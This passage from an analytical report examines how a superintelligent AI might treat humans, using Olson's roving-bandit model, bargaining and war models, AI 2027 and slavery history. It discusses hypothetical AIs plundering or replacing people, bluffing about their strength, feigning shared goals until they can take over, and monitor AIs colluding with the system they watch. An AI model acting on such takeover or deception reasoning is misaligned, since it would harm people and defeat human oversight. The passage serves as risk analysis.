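The numerator is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of plundering. The denominator is how far its income falls after it plunders. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the discount factor has to be at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At that value, taxing and plundering are each worth 120. At 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and plundering only 190. The same condition applies when people can flee to a rival, except that the AI's income falls after plundering because they have left.

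An AI strong enough to be dangerous could probably prevent both punishment and escape, so most of the protection in Thompson's model comes from the AI's patience. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can be restored from a backup. The model also requires only modest patience, since a discount factor of 0.67 means valuing a gain next year a third less than the same gain today.

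But even a long-lived agent may be unwilling to wait. If the AI can invest what it takes and earn a yearly return of *r*, a gain next year is worth only 1 / (1 + *r*) of the same gain now, and that fraction is its discount factor. A discount factor of 0.67 corresponds to a return of 50 percent. An AI that could double its stock of factories every year would earn 100 percent, which puts its discount factor at 0.5. It would do better to take everything people have and build more factories. Growth that fast could not last, so the incentive to plunder would be greatest in the early years, when Greenblatt expects the AIs' industrial expansion to cause most of the deaths.

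Fear of losing power has a similar effect. Olson says that a ruler who cares only about getting through the next year will seize any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. At the extreme, he becomes a roving bandit again. Suppose an AI cared equally about every year but saw a more than one-in-three chance each year that a newer system would replace it. Its effective discount factor would then be below 0.67.

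Thompson draws a warning from this for AI developers. Some researchers, including Joe Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley, have suggested that AIs with short-term goals would be less likely to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson thinks giving AIs such goals might backfire, because a short-sighted AI has more reason to plunder. That would be a serious problem once such an AI had power over people, but the proposal is meant to make it less likely to get that power, and his model doesn't cover the stage before it does.

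He also thinks a patient AI might bind itself, for example by fixing a maximum tax, so that people feel safe enough to invest and produce more. Olson is less hopeful about such promises, because nobody can overrule an autocrat and so his subjects can never be sure he will keep his word. A superintelligence might find a technical way to make its promises binding, but people would have to be able to check that it had done so.

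The argument assumes a keeper that wants the largest possible income from its subjects. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), Cowen objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which describes Stalin and Mao poorly. A paperclip maximiser would fit the theory better than either of them, but an AI with a muddle of half-learned goals might not.

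### What the best tax leaves people with

Even a very patient keeper may leave people badly off. Suppose people would produce 100 if nobody taxed them, and each percentage point of tax lowers their output by one because they have less reason to work. At a tax rate *t*, output is 100(1 − *t*) and the keeper collects 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is highest at a rate of 50 percent. Output is then 50, of which the keeper takes 25 and people keep 25. People end up with 75 less than they would have had untaxed, but the keeper gains only 25 because the other 50 is never produced.

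Thompson's model only ranks the outcomes, so it cannot show how bad this would be. People lose less from taxation than from plunder, whether taxation leaves them comfortable or barely alive.

The keeper might give back some of what it takes as roads, clinics or schools. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a bandit who can hold a territory gains by paying for public goods, because these make his subjects more productive. A keeper that takes half of everything gets half of the benefit, so it keeps spending as long as each extra unit raises output by more than two units. That could be worth a great deal to people, and Olson calls the gains over anarchy "often colossal". But the keeper would have no reason to pay for a park or a hospice that raised no revenue.

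McGuire and Olson also compare the autocrat with a ruling majority that works for a living. The majority taxes less, because high taxes reduce its own earnings as well as everyone else's. In the example above, a ruler that earned a third of all income in the market would choose a tax rate of 25 percent instead of 50. If it earned half or more, it would levy no tax for its own benefit. This restraint depends on the ruler earning its income in the economy it taxes. A superintelligence that got most of its income from its own machines would lose little of that income when people worked less, so it would tax much as the autocrat does.

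Letting people govern themselves under the keeper would be of no practical use to them, at least for anything that needs taxes. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, prove that if an autocrat let a province levy its own taxes and spend them on whatever its residents wanted, even a perfectly democratic local government would choose to do nothing. The autocrat's tax is already so high that adding to it would cost the residents more than the extra public goods were worth. They would want a tax cut instead, which their local government has no power to give them.

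The models also don't specify how many people the keeper would want. Thompson treats humanity as a single player with a single payoff, so nobody in the model is too old or too ill to work. Olson's ruler protects his subjects because they pay tax, which gives him a reason to protect workers and children who will become workers, but not anyone who will always need more than they produce.

### From taxation to slavery

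In his conclusion, Thompson says he thinks slavery fits the same model, with the AI as a rational slave-owner instead of a rational autocrat. A patient owner would give people food, healthcare and education if this raised the total it could extract from them over time. Torture that lowered their output would be a waste, so he sees the owner's self-interest as "a shield against gratuitous cruelty".

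The agent's self-interest protects people only from "gratuitous" cruelty, meaning cruelty that lowers output. If frightened people worked harder, the same self-interest would be a reason to frighten them.

Slavery can also leave people worse off than taxation, because an owner who uses force only has to keep them able to work, while a ruler who relies on taxes has to leave them enough to make them want to. Suppose the keeper in the tax example could force people to produce 80 a year, and that feeding, housing and guarding them took 30. It would gain 50 a year, twice what it gets from the best tax. A keeper with cheap and reliable guards might therefore choose slavery from the start, and people could no longer count on the 25 they kept under taxation. Historical evidence is needed to judge how far real owners' interests protected the people they owned.

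### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last situation, the AI has only one chance to take anything from people, perhaps because many AIs have a weak claim to the same zinc. It has no future tax income to protect, so Olson's argument no longer applies. Thompson turns instead to Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which describes the trade in ivory, beeswax and wild rubber in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century.

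Middlemen travelled in caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, from the coast to villages in the interior. They controlled the supply of guns and were often strong enough to rob the villages, most of which had no defences. The villagers protected themselves by having very little worth stealing. They would not gather rubber or hunt elephants until a trader had paid them, usually in things they soon used up, such as alcohol, tobacco or cloth. The trader then had to wait months or years for his goods. Once he had paid, he needed the villagers alive and well, so he had a reason to protect them from other caravans. By the end of the century, according to Leeson, legitimate exports from these producers through Angola alone came to nearly $4 million a year.

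Thompson puts humanity in the villagers' place. People make only enough zinc for their own use unless the AI pays in advance. The trade is worth *E* to the AI, and ignoring people and looking for zinc elsewhere is worth *I*. The zinc arrives later, so the AI multiplies *E* by a discount factor for the wait. The AI pays if that factor is at least *I*/*E*. For example, if the trade is worth 80 and ignoring people is worth 60, the factor has to be at least 0.75. A less patient AI would leave people alone, and they would live at subsistence.

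In Thompson's model, people get their highest payoff when the AI pays in advance. This payoff is the same as when a government could protect them and higher than what they get from the monopolist that taxes them, contrary to his claim that their welfare gets worse from each situation to the next. They do better because Thompson lets them refuse to produce when the AI pays in advance, whereas he gives them no choices under the monopolist. If refusal works against an AI that has only one chance, it is not obvious why people could not try it against a monopolist.

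It may not work against either, because the model leaves out threats. The AI can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but it can't threaten to destroy a city's water supply unless they produce zinc. People would give in if they believed the threat and losing the water was worse than working for nothing. In a single encounter they might doubt it, since wrecking the waterworks takes effort and produces no zinc.

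A powerful AI could remove that doubt. It could punish one group as an example to the rest, or build a device to punish automatically. It could also put guards over the workers, so that each punishment made them work for the next hour. A travelling caravan would have had to stay and govern a village to supervise it all year, but an AI with plenty of machines could do this easily.

Leeson's own evidence suggests that withholding fails when the stronger party wants the people themselves. Villagers could leave rubber in the forest, but they could not withhold themselves as easily, and buying on credit did little to deter traders who wanted slaves. Sources from the first half of the century, when the slave trade mattered more, rarely mention such credit, while later ones mention it often. Credit did not end the use of force either. When one chief couldn't repay a trader, the trader took ten men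 and ten goats. An AI that wanted human labour would be in much the same position as the slave traders.

Even without threats, people might get very little for their work. Leeson points out that a caravan with no competitors could have paid villagers barely more than they would have had without trading. A superintelligence with no rivals would be in the same position. People could hold out together for a better price, but Olson argues that very large groups can't do this voluntarily, because each member who holds out bears the whole loss and gets only a tiny share of the gain. With billions of people to choose from, the AI could deal with whoever asked for the least.

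### Whether human work would stay worth having

All of this assumes that the AI wants what people produce. Thompson defends the assumption in a footnote, using comparative advantage. He argues that even if the AI were better than people at everything, it would gain by leaving them the work they were least bad at.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can make either ten tonnes of zinc or ten engineering designs, while a person can make either one tonne of zinc or a hundredth of a design. The machine gives up one design for each tonne of zinc it makes, but the person gives up only a hundredth of a design. The AI should therefore keep its machines on engineering and get its zinc from people, and it would gain by trading them anything less than one design per tonne. Thompson applies the same reasoning to grander engineering, such as interstellar projects and nanomachines.

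The argument from comparative advantage holds as long as the AI has a fixed number of machines. If it can build more, it can put some of them to work on zinc without giving up any designs. Land, energy and materials then limit what it can produce, and people need those too. Suppose the inputs that keep one person alive and working for a year yield 5 units of output. If the same inputs would yield 8 units when used for machines, the AI loses 3 units a year by keeping the person. The person still has a comparative advantage in something, as horses did after the car arrived, but that doesn't guarantee an income large enough to live on.

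The result is the same in a free market with no keeper. An owner of the inputs can sell them for up to 8 to someone who runs machines, but for no more than 5 to the person. *wages under superintelligence* makes a similar argument about capital. If AI gets more output than people from every unit of capital, whatever the task, people can no longer afford tools, and their wages fall to what they can earn with their bare hands. Even that requires land and food. The post concludes that avoiding this would take redistribution or other political reform, which people can bring about only while they still have political power.

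People who owned enough land could grow their own food no matter how unproductive they were by the AI's standards, but only if the AI respected their ownership. People could also earn a living if the AI wanted something that only a human could supply, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the AI would want such a thing or respect human ownership of land.

### When it pays to replace people

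Thompson's monopolist can trade, tax or steal, but it has no way to replace people with machines. It is easy to add one, though the extension that follows is this report's own and not his. Suppose that the keeper can replace people at a one-off cost *K* and then gets a return of *R* every year, starting at once. Taxing people is still worth *T* / (1 − δ). Replacing them is worth *R* / (1 − δ) − *K*, so the keeper replaces them when

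*R* − *T* > (1 − δ)*K*.

If *T* is still 40, *R* is 45 and *K* is 200, replacing people gains the keeper 5 a year. Replacing them is worthwhile when (1 − δ) × 200 is less than 5, that is, when the discount factor δ is above 0.975. The table shows what each choice is worth at three discount factors.

| Discount factor | Plunder | Tax | Replace | Best for the keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | −110 | Plunder |
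| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 250 | Tax |
| 0.99 | 1,090 | 4,000 | 4,300 | Replace |

A patient enough keeper therefore won't plunder people, but an even more patient one will replace them, because it is willing to spend 200 to gain 5 a year. The keeper here plunders people if it can earn more than 50 percent a year elsewhere, taxes them if it can earn between about 2.6 and 50 percent, and replaces them if it can earn even less. Thompson's main reason for optimism is that a superintelligence would be extremely patient, but with these numbers an extremely patient keeper replaces people.

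These numbers are illustrative. If machines could never return more than the tax, the keeper would not replace people, however patient it was. If *K* fell from 200 to 50, replacement would begin at a discount factor of 0.9. The extension also leaves out plunder before replacement. A keeper that planned to replace people would have no reason to spare their property, so it might take everything in the first year and pay for the machines in the second. That would lower the threshold for replacement from 0.975 to about 0.964.

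The keeper can also gain by replacing people with machines that produce less, because it doesn't count the output people keep for themselves. In the tax example, people produce 50 and the keeper gets 25. Machines that yielded 30 after running costs would give the keeper more, so a patient keeper would switch if *K* was low enough.

An AI that replaces people loses this incentive to sustain them. What happens to them then depends on whether it wants the land and energy they use and whether it has another reason to spare them. Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that has little reason to steal but does people great harm as a side effect of its work. He suggests that people might pay it to do less harm, citing Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that those who suffer from pollution can sometimes bargain with the polluter. But people would need to have something the AI wants, and a self-sufficient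 AI wants little from them. They would also need a way to stop the AI from taking what they have.

### What AI still needs people for

No AI system could replace people in this way today. People mine the metals, run the chip factories and power stations, and repair the data centres. An AI that killed everyone now would soon lose its electricity and would not have enough robots to restore it. In the extension, *K* is currently too high for any AI to meet, because it includes the machines for every job that keeps AI running.

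A few jobs that machines can't do might be enough to keep some people indispensable, but that would protect only the people who do those jobs and those who feed, train and look after them. If machines took over mining and power generation but could not repair chip-making equipment, the AI would still need repair technicians but not miners. It could therefore stop needing a large human population long before it could do without people entirely.

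People are also spending heavily on making AI more capable, as Butler feared. Thompson cites figures from Stanford's AI Index that show global private investment in AI rising from $5 billion in 2013 to $150 billion in 2024. He also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, which put the chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. These forecasts are uncertain, and machines that outperform people could replace them only once enough had been built. A superintelligence might build them much faster than people could.

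If *K* is high now but falling, a patient AI has a reason to wait. It could tax people lightly, or cooperate with them, while it needed them, and use part of what they produced to build the machines that would replace them. Good treatment during that period would therefore be weak evidence of how it would treat people afterwards.

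## Why a large gap in power makes the conflict worse

People do better in Thompson's models when they can punish the AI, leave it or refuse to produce for it, because each of these leaves the AI worse off without a deal.

Suppose people and an AI can produce 100 units a year by cooperating, and people get nothing if the two sides fail to agree. If the AI can get 20 units on its own, cooperation adds 80. Splitting that gain equally gives people 40 and the AI 60. If the AI can get 90 on its own, the gain is only 10, so people get 5 and the AI gets 95. Once the AI can get 100 or more on its own, it gains nothing from a deal.

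In each case people get half of what their cooperation adds, regardless of how much they need. If it takes 30 to keep everyone comfortable, people are comfortable in the first case and destitute in the second, even though the AI likes them just as much in both.

A more capable AI might also make cooperation more productive. If the two sides could produce 1,000 together and the AI could get 900 alone, people would receive 50. Their share would fall from 40 percent to 5 percent, but they would be richer than before. The AI's growing power therefore makes people poorer only if it reduces how much their help adds. That is likely if machines can eventually do every job with less land and energy than people need.

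The equal split overstates what people would likely get, because it assumes that both sides can hold out equally long. People who would run out of food in a month would probably accept less than half from an AI that could wait for years.

### When the AI can fight

The example assumes that the AI walks away if there is no deal, but it might attack instead. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a common political science model that treats war as a lottery in which the winner takes everything the fighting has not destroyed.

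Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning and *d* the share of resources that a war would destroy. Fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to people, so neither side will accept less than that in a deal. These amounts add up to 1 − *d*, which leaves *d* to share out if they avoid war, so both sides can gain from a deal. The table shows how people's prospects change as the AI gets stronger and its victory becomes less destructive.

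| AI's chance of winning | Share that war would destroy | Least people would accept | Most the AI would leave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

In the last row, peace is still better for both sides, but people gain very little from it. Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. In his view, a bargaining model does not apply to a person treading on an ant-hill, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as its advantage grows.

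He also thinks that an AI and humanity would find it hard to keep a deal, because the AI's power would probably continue to grow. Suppose the two sides are competing for 100 a year for eleven years. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, but war would destroy a fifth of the yearly total, leaving the winner with 80 a year. Fighting is then worth 440 to each side on average, while an equal split is worth 550, so both should prefer the split.

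But suppose the AI's chance of winning rises to 95 percent from the second year. It will insist on at least 76 a year, leaving people at most 24. Even if people took all 100 in the first year, they could expect at most 340 in total, so they would do better to fight immediately. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first or to hide how fast it is improving. One remedy Goldstein suggests is limiting how far AI capabilities may increase.

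Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself may gain from a deal with people, and from pretending to share their goals, while it is too weak to disempower them. But it wants to be as sure as possible that nobody can switch it off, so the deal would probably last only until it could take over. They argue that agreements between human groups tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each can destroy the other. If one found a way to destroy the other with high certainty, that reason for peace would disappear.

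Bengio and colleagues consider the more hopeful comparison of AI to a predator, which needs its prey for food and so has a reason not to hunt it to extinction. They think AI may be more like an invasive species. Predators and their prey occupy different places in nature, whereas developers design AI systems to do what people do.

The argument about deals is strongest for an AI that would go to great lengths to make itself slightly safer. An AI that could tolerate a small risk of being switched off might keep the agreement. The comparison with invasive species also leaves out any reason the stronger side might have to keep the weaker one alive. An AI that still wanted something from people would have such a reason even after it became far more powerful than they were, but it could then change the terms of the agreement.

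### Living side by side

There is still a case for expecting peace, because agents with different goals very often trade with, avoid or ignore each other. People could probably kill many more jellyfish than they do, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. Greater capability would make it easier for an AI to wipe people out, but also easier to avoid them or find something worth trading, so we can't predict from its power alone which it would choose.

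An AI's power alone is not a good reason to conclude that it would exterminate people, but they could still survive on bad terms. If the AI wants the land people farm, it can avoid a conflict by going elsewhere only if the land there is nearly as good. If it trades with people, their share depends on what they add. A weaker species can also survive beside a stronger one with a small part of its former numbers and no say in where it lives.

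*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and argues that a very wide gap in power could be good for people's welfare. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of people taking something valuable from them. A technologically mature superintelligence would have no such use for people, so it would have no reason to put them in bad conditions. It could also look after them easily and guard against any danger they posed.

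The post's author thinks that people might then live very well on a tiny share of the universe's resources, if the AI cared about them even slightly. Similarly, people probably wouldn't let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were completely safe and took almost no effort. But people in that position would never have the resources to become the AI's equals.

If this is right, the conflict is worst while the AI can overpower people but still wants something they would rather not give, such as hard labour or their bodies for experiments. As the gap widens further, the AI has little self-interested reason to exploit people or to keep them alive, and how it treats them depends almost entirely on whether it cares about them.

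One commenter called this a "very fragile equilibrium", because people would die out if the AI valued them slightly less and would have a real share of power if it valued them slightly more. Another pointed out that an AI in a hurry might use up the biosphere before it helped anyone. The author accepts that a stingy enough AI could let everyone now alive die and still preserve the species by recreating humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

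### Claims that people cannot check

Each side's beliefs about the other also affect the bargain. Suppose an AI that could get only 20 on its own convinces people that it could get 90. They will settle for 5 when they could have had 40, so the AI gains 35 a year by lying. People can also lose by doubting everything the AI says. If it really could get 90 and they hold out for 40, they are asking for more than the whole gain from cooperation, and they end up with nothing.

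Goldstein expects both kinds of mistake. He points out that nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI test into a chance of winning a war, and that the workings of AI systems are hard to interpret. This leaves plenty of opportunity to bluff. He also expects people to be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could ever be more than a docile servant.

The problem gets worse once the AI is in charge, because people can't easily check whether it is doing its best for them. Suppose it announces that food will be short for ten years, or that nobody can safely go outdoors. A person can tell that she is hungry, but not whether a different plan would have fed her. People can sometimes check the answers of something more intelligent than they are, just as someone who could never have completed a crossword can often see that the finished one is right. But to check whether the AI is doing its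 best, they would have to know what else it could have done.

Another AI could do the checking if it were nearly as capable and on people's side. AI 2027, a fictional history of the near future published in April 2025, describes how this might fail. An imaginary company called OpenBrain uses its older AI systems to monitor its newest one, but two of the three monitors are obsolete and the third is conspiring with the newest system, which also designed much of the monitoring.

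Later in the story, the American and Chinese AIs propose a joint successor that they say will want both countries to flourish. Inspectors watch America replace its AI with the successor, but they never find out that it actually serves a compromise between the two AIs. The story shows that a second AI protects people only if they can tell whose interests it serves, though it isn't evidence that any of these events will happen.

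### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Even a keeper that means well will sometimes be wrong about what people want. When a government makes a bad mistake, people can complain, vote it out or, as a last resort, rebel. These options limit how long a bad policy lasts, though they don't guarantee a good government.

How much time people spend under bad arrangements depends heavily on whether they can correct them. Suppose a good arrangement has a 1 percent chance each year of turning into a bad one. If people have a 20 percent chance each year of correcting a bad arrangement, they will spend a little under 5 percent of the time under bad arrangements in the long run. If they can never correct one, the chance that they are living under a bad arrangement is about 63 percent after a century and keeps rising.

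The keeper might notice and correct its own mistakes, but only those that mattered to its own goals. If it wanted healthy workers, it would soon fix a diet that made them ill. But if it had separated families to simplify housing, and output did not suffer, it would have no reason to reunite them.

Developers might try to prevent bad changes by fixing the AI's goals permanently before it takes charge, but Sparrow points out that the AI's fixed idea of people's interests may come to differ from their own. People's idea of a good life has changed a great deal in the last three hundred years. An AI that had permanently adopted the views of 1726 would now be protecting some arrangements that hardly anyone wants.

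### Changing the people

So far we have considered only how the keeper might treat people as they are. A powerful enough keeper could also change what people want.

A keeper might want people to be content because contented people need fewer guards and work more willingly. Suppose a person needs 50 units of resources a year to be content, and the keeper gives her 10. It could make her content by giving her another 40 every year. If it could instead use 100 units once to alter her so that 10 a year was enough, it would have used less in total by the end of the third year. If it also wanted people to be happy as an end in itself, it would have even more reason to look for the easiest way of making them happy.

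It would have many ways to do this. It could choose what children learned and whom they met, or persuade adults one at a time, with endless patience and a full record of each person's life. It could drug people or edit their genes. It could also change people over generations by deciding who had children, as breeders do with dogs.

The "race" ending of the OpenBrain story is an extreme case of this. For a while after the AIs' deal, most people are comfortable. They live on a generous income and have better entertainment than anyone has had before, and many who once distrusted the AI have changed their minds after long conversations with it. In 2030 the AI finds that people are in the way of its factories and kills them with biological weapons, keeping scans of their brains. Later, bioengineered creatures that resemble people about as much as corgis resemble wolves sit all day in something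 like an office, reading reports of what the AI is doing and enthusiastically approving everything.

In the story, the AI keeps these creatures because they satisfy some of its drives. A real AI could plausibly develop similar drives. Developers train many AI systems partly on people's approval of their answers, so a system could end up wanting approval for its own sake. Satisfying real people takes work because they object to some things, so a creature that approves of everything gives the AI the same approval with less effort. The AI in the story therefore does very well by the measure of approval, even though humanity no longer exists.

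Contentment is normally good evidence about how people are treated, because good treatment is more likely to produce it. Suppose that 90 percent of well-treated people say they are content but only 20 percent of badly treated people do. If a stranger has an even chance of being well treated, hearing her say she is content raises that chance to about 82 percent. Now suppose the keeper can make 99 percent of people content however it treats them. Even if she is sincere, her answer is then no evidence of how she is treated, and the chance stays at 50 percent.

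The altered people may really be well off, as someone who thinks welfare is just happiness could argue, but that doesn't mean the keeper has served the interests of the people who came before them. Similarly, a landlord doesn't satisfy a tenant who dislikes damp by replacing her with one who likes it.

Schools and friends change what people want all the time, usually without wronging them. A sensible test of whether a change wrongs people is whether they would have agreed to it beforehand, had they known what it would do and why somebody wanted to make it. But they would have to answer before the AI started changing their opinions, because afterwards it could make them agree to the change as easily as it could make them content.

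### Gentle usage without justice

The question of what such a powerful AI would owe people closely resembles one that David Hume considered in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where humans were the stronger side. He held that the rules of justice, by which he mainly meant rules of property, exist because they are useful to those who observe them. He then imagined creatures who live among us and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment.

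Hume concluded that the laws of humanity would bind us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that we would not, properly speaking, owe them justice. They could own nothing, since they would have to hand over whatever we wanted. He says only our compassion and kindness would restrain us.

Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that these creatures are rational, so they can obey orders, give up possessions and resent their inferior status. But they are not parties to the conventions that create rights and do not benefit from those conventions, and they lack the power to make anyone else suffer for their resentment.

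A superintelligence would put people in the place of Hume's creatures, except that a misaligned AI might have no compassion. Hume could expect the creatures' human masters to have some, because he thought compassion was part of human nature, but he did not think it was very reliable even among humans. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine themselves in the masters' position, and that they had thrown off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity".

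The philosopher David Gauthier built a complete moral theory on a similar foundation in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argues that morality consists of the constraints that rational, self-interested agents would accept because each does better when everyone observes them. In simple cases like the bargaining example, his rule for sharing the gains from cooperation also produces an equal split. Like Hume, he ties people's claims to what others can gain from cooperating with them. He accepts that this kind of morality excludes animals and people with severe congenital disabilities. It would also exclude humans in their dealings with a superintelligence if they had nothing to offer it.

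Gauthier does protect the weak in one way that Hume does not. He says nobody may begin the bargain with an advantage gained by making the other side worse off. If the AI could get 90 without a deal only by seizing people's land, it could not use that figure as its starting point. He defends this partly by arguing that people coerced into an agreement have no reason to keep it once the coercion stops. That might persuade a master who was tired of paying guards, but an AI with inexpensive, tireless guards would never need to stop the coercion.

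Many critics treat the exclusion of the weak as proof that the theory is wrong. Brian Barry argued in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that an agreement that merely reflects bargaining power is not what we mean by justice, because much of the point of justice is to protect the weak. Allen Buchanan objected in 1990 that people's ability to contribute depends partly on how others have arranged the work. A wheelchair user may be unable to contribute to a firm whose offices can only be reached by stairs, and it would be odd if that inability determined what the firm owed her. The same applies to people who can't contribute because an AI has built an economy with no place for them. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argues that what we owe others depends on what they need for a life with dignity, whether or not cooperating with them benefits us.

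The critics are more convincing about what justice requires, but their theories don't give a selfish agent a reason to be just, which is what Gauthier was trying to provide. A keeper could understand Nussbaum's argument perfectly and still not act on it. Hume's account is therefore a better guide to what people could expect from a keeper that cares only about its own goals.

### Whether a kind master would be so bad

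Hume's creatures are clearly dominated in Pettit's sense, because only their masters' kindness protects them. Pettit compares a dominated person to a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes but can pull on the reins at any moment. Sparrow thinks that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", and that people under a friendly superintelligence would be in much the same position.

He thinks this would affect people's lives even if the AI never interfered. They would have a reason to flatter it and avoid annoying it, much as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them. Making plans would be harder, because they would always have to consider how it might react. He says many women and employees already know what it is like to depend on the whims of somebody more powerful.

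Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People could not meet a superintelligence on those terms. But the test only works if people know where they stand, and a keeper able to change people could stop them feeling dominated while still dominating them. Pettit's definition has a similar weakness. It depends on whether the powerful must follow other people's interests as those people judge them, and a keeper might shape those judgements first.

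In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) objects that if domination by a friendly AI is reason enough to want no such AI, as Sparrow argues, then we should also want God not to exist. God, as many philosophers conceive of God, is more powerful than any AI and could interfere in people's lives at will. People could neither overthrow God nor meet God as an equal. Luck expects this conclusion to trouble anyone who hopes there is a God, whether or not they believe in one.

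Luck then describes two futures. In both, technology has made people decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack alien civilisations to protect their luxury. In the first future, their AI cannot act against their interests, and they destroy or dominate all other intelligent life. In the second, the AI can act against their interests when that is right, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, and that people should therefore want as much freedom as they can have while leaving a well-motivated AI able to step in when it ought to, rather than complete freedom.

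He supports this with an argument by the philosopher Anca Gheaus about parents. Parents dominate their children, and she argues that nobody could prevent this altogether without depriving children of adequate care and intimacy, so the best we can do is keep it as small as possible.

Luck makes a good case that domination is not always the worst option. His examples give weaker support for domination by a keeper that has its own reasons to keep people alive. God in his argument is perfectly good, and his second AI interferes only when it should, while a misaligned keeper interferes when that serves its goals. Parents also answer to courts and to other adults, and their children grow up. The aliens do better in the second future, but Luck admits that this future is not better for people by their own standards at the time. He is not especially confident that a friendly AI would be the right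 kind of agent to have such power.

Others think Sparrow's concern for status is misplaced. Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who said in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet" and be taken care of all the time. Plenty of people would accept a master in return for a cure for a child's illness, and it is not obvious that they would be wrong. Sparrow himself grants that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pet.

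But somebody who cares only about welfare still has a reason to care about control. In the bargaining example, people go from 40 to 5 because the AI's alternatives improve, even though its feelings about them don't change. If they had kept enough control to make the AI honour the old terms, they would still have 40. The two views lead to different conclusions only if the AI is sure to stay kind, in which case Wozniak could be content with the arrangement but Sparrow would still object. And people would have to judge the AI's kindness before they gave up control, when an unkind AI would have good reason to seem kind.

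## How owners and rulers treated the people they lived off

Thompson argues that a patient slave-owner's self-interest would protect the people he owned from gratuitous cruelty. Real slave-owners left detailed records, so we can check how much protection their self-interest gave. We can also check this for armed groups that tax villages and for governments funded by oil instead of taxes.

### Whether to buy people or raise them

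John Newton captained slave ships before he became a clergyman and an opponent of the trade. In *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade* (1788), he recalls what a planter in Antigua told him in 1751. Planters there had calculated whether it was cheaper to give slaves moderate work and enough food to reach old age, or to wear them out and buy new ones. They found that wearing them out was much cheaper, and on several estates a slave seldom lived more than nine years. The evidence is Newton's memory of a conversation, published 37 years later in a tract against the trade, but every owner faced the same choice for as long as slave ships kept arriving.

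The population figures seem at first to support the planter. Ships landed about two million or more captives in the British Caribbean, yet only about 665,000 enslaved people lived there when Britain ended slavery in 1834. Fewer than 400,000 captives came directly from Africa to what is now the United States, where nearly four million enslaved people lived in 1860.

By March 1808, both Britain and the United States had outlawed the import of captives. An owner who lost a worker then had to raise a child or buy somebody already in the region, which cost more. If replacement cost were all that mattered, both enslaved populations should have started to grow.

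The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 1.2 million in the 1810 census to 3.95 million in the 1860 census. In the British Caribbean, the historian B. W. Higman's reconstruction shows a fall from about 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834, mostly because deaths exceeded births. The American timing also doesn't fit the simple explanation that owners kept people alive because replacing them had become expensive. In Virginia and Maryland, births had exceeded deaths since the first half of the eighteenth century, when planters could still buy captives from Africa.

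Disease and the type of crop explain much of the difference. Many captives died within a few years of arriving, and most were male, so a population that relied on imports had few mothers. Sugar work was also exceptionally hard, with night shifts in the boiling houses at harvest. Michael Tadman argues in *The Demographic Cost of Sugar* (2000) that the crop mattered more than the country, because deaths exceeded births in the sugar districts of Louisiana too. But the enslaved population of Barbados, an old sugar colony where most people were born on the island and women outnumbered men, grew after imports ended.

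Louisiana's sugar planters could also buy young men from other states. A population can therefore grow as a whole while some owners work people to death, if those owners can get replacements from elsewhere.

Caribbean planters began to reward births as captives became more expensive to replace and abolition looked more likely. A Jamaican law of the 1790s excused women with six living children from hard labour. These rewards did not stop the decline of the enslaved population in Jamaica, where planters had spent a century building estates that depended on imported captives. A keeper that starts to value people more may not be able to undo earlier damage quickly.

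### The dispute over *Time on the Cross*

*Time on the Cross* (1974), by the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, makes the best-known argument that owners' self-interest protected slaves. They argued that American slavery was profitable and efficient, and that owners who wanted profit had good reason to look after their workers. They estimated that slaves ate more calories than free Americans, and that a typical field hand received, in food, clothing, housing and care, about 90 percent of the income he produced over his lifetime.

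Herbert Gutman, in *Slavery and the Numbers Game* (1975), and Paul David and colleagues, in *Reckoning with Slavery* (1976), disputed nearly all of this. Richard Sutch, who worked with David, objected that the diet estimates came from what a sample of large plantations grew and did not sell or feed to animals, so any mistake in those figures would show up as extra food for the slaves. The 90 percent figure also depends on treating income in later life as worth much less than income at birth, which gives far more weight to what a child eats than to what an adult produces.

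The most famous exchange was about whipping. Fogel and Engerman used the records of Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana planter, to calculate an average of 0.7 whippings per worker per year. Gutman pointed out that the same records show 160 whippings in two years, or one about every four and a half days. Barrow did not need to whip everyone often, since people who had seen a whipping knew what could happen to them. Perhaps little of this violence was gratuitous in Thompson's sense, because the threat of it made people work.

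### Well-fed workers and starving children

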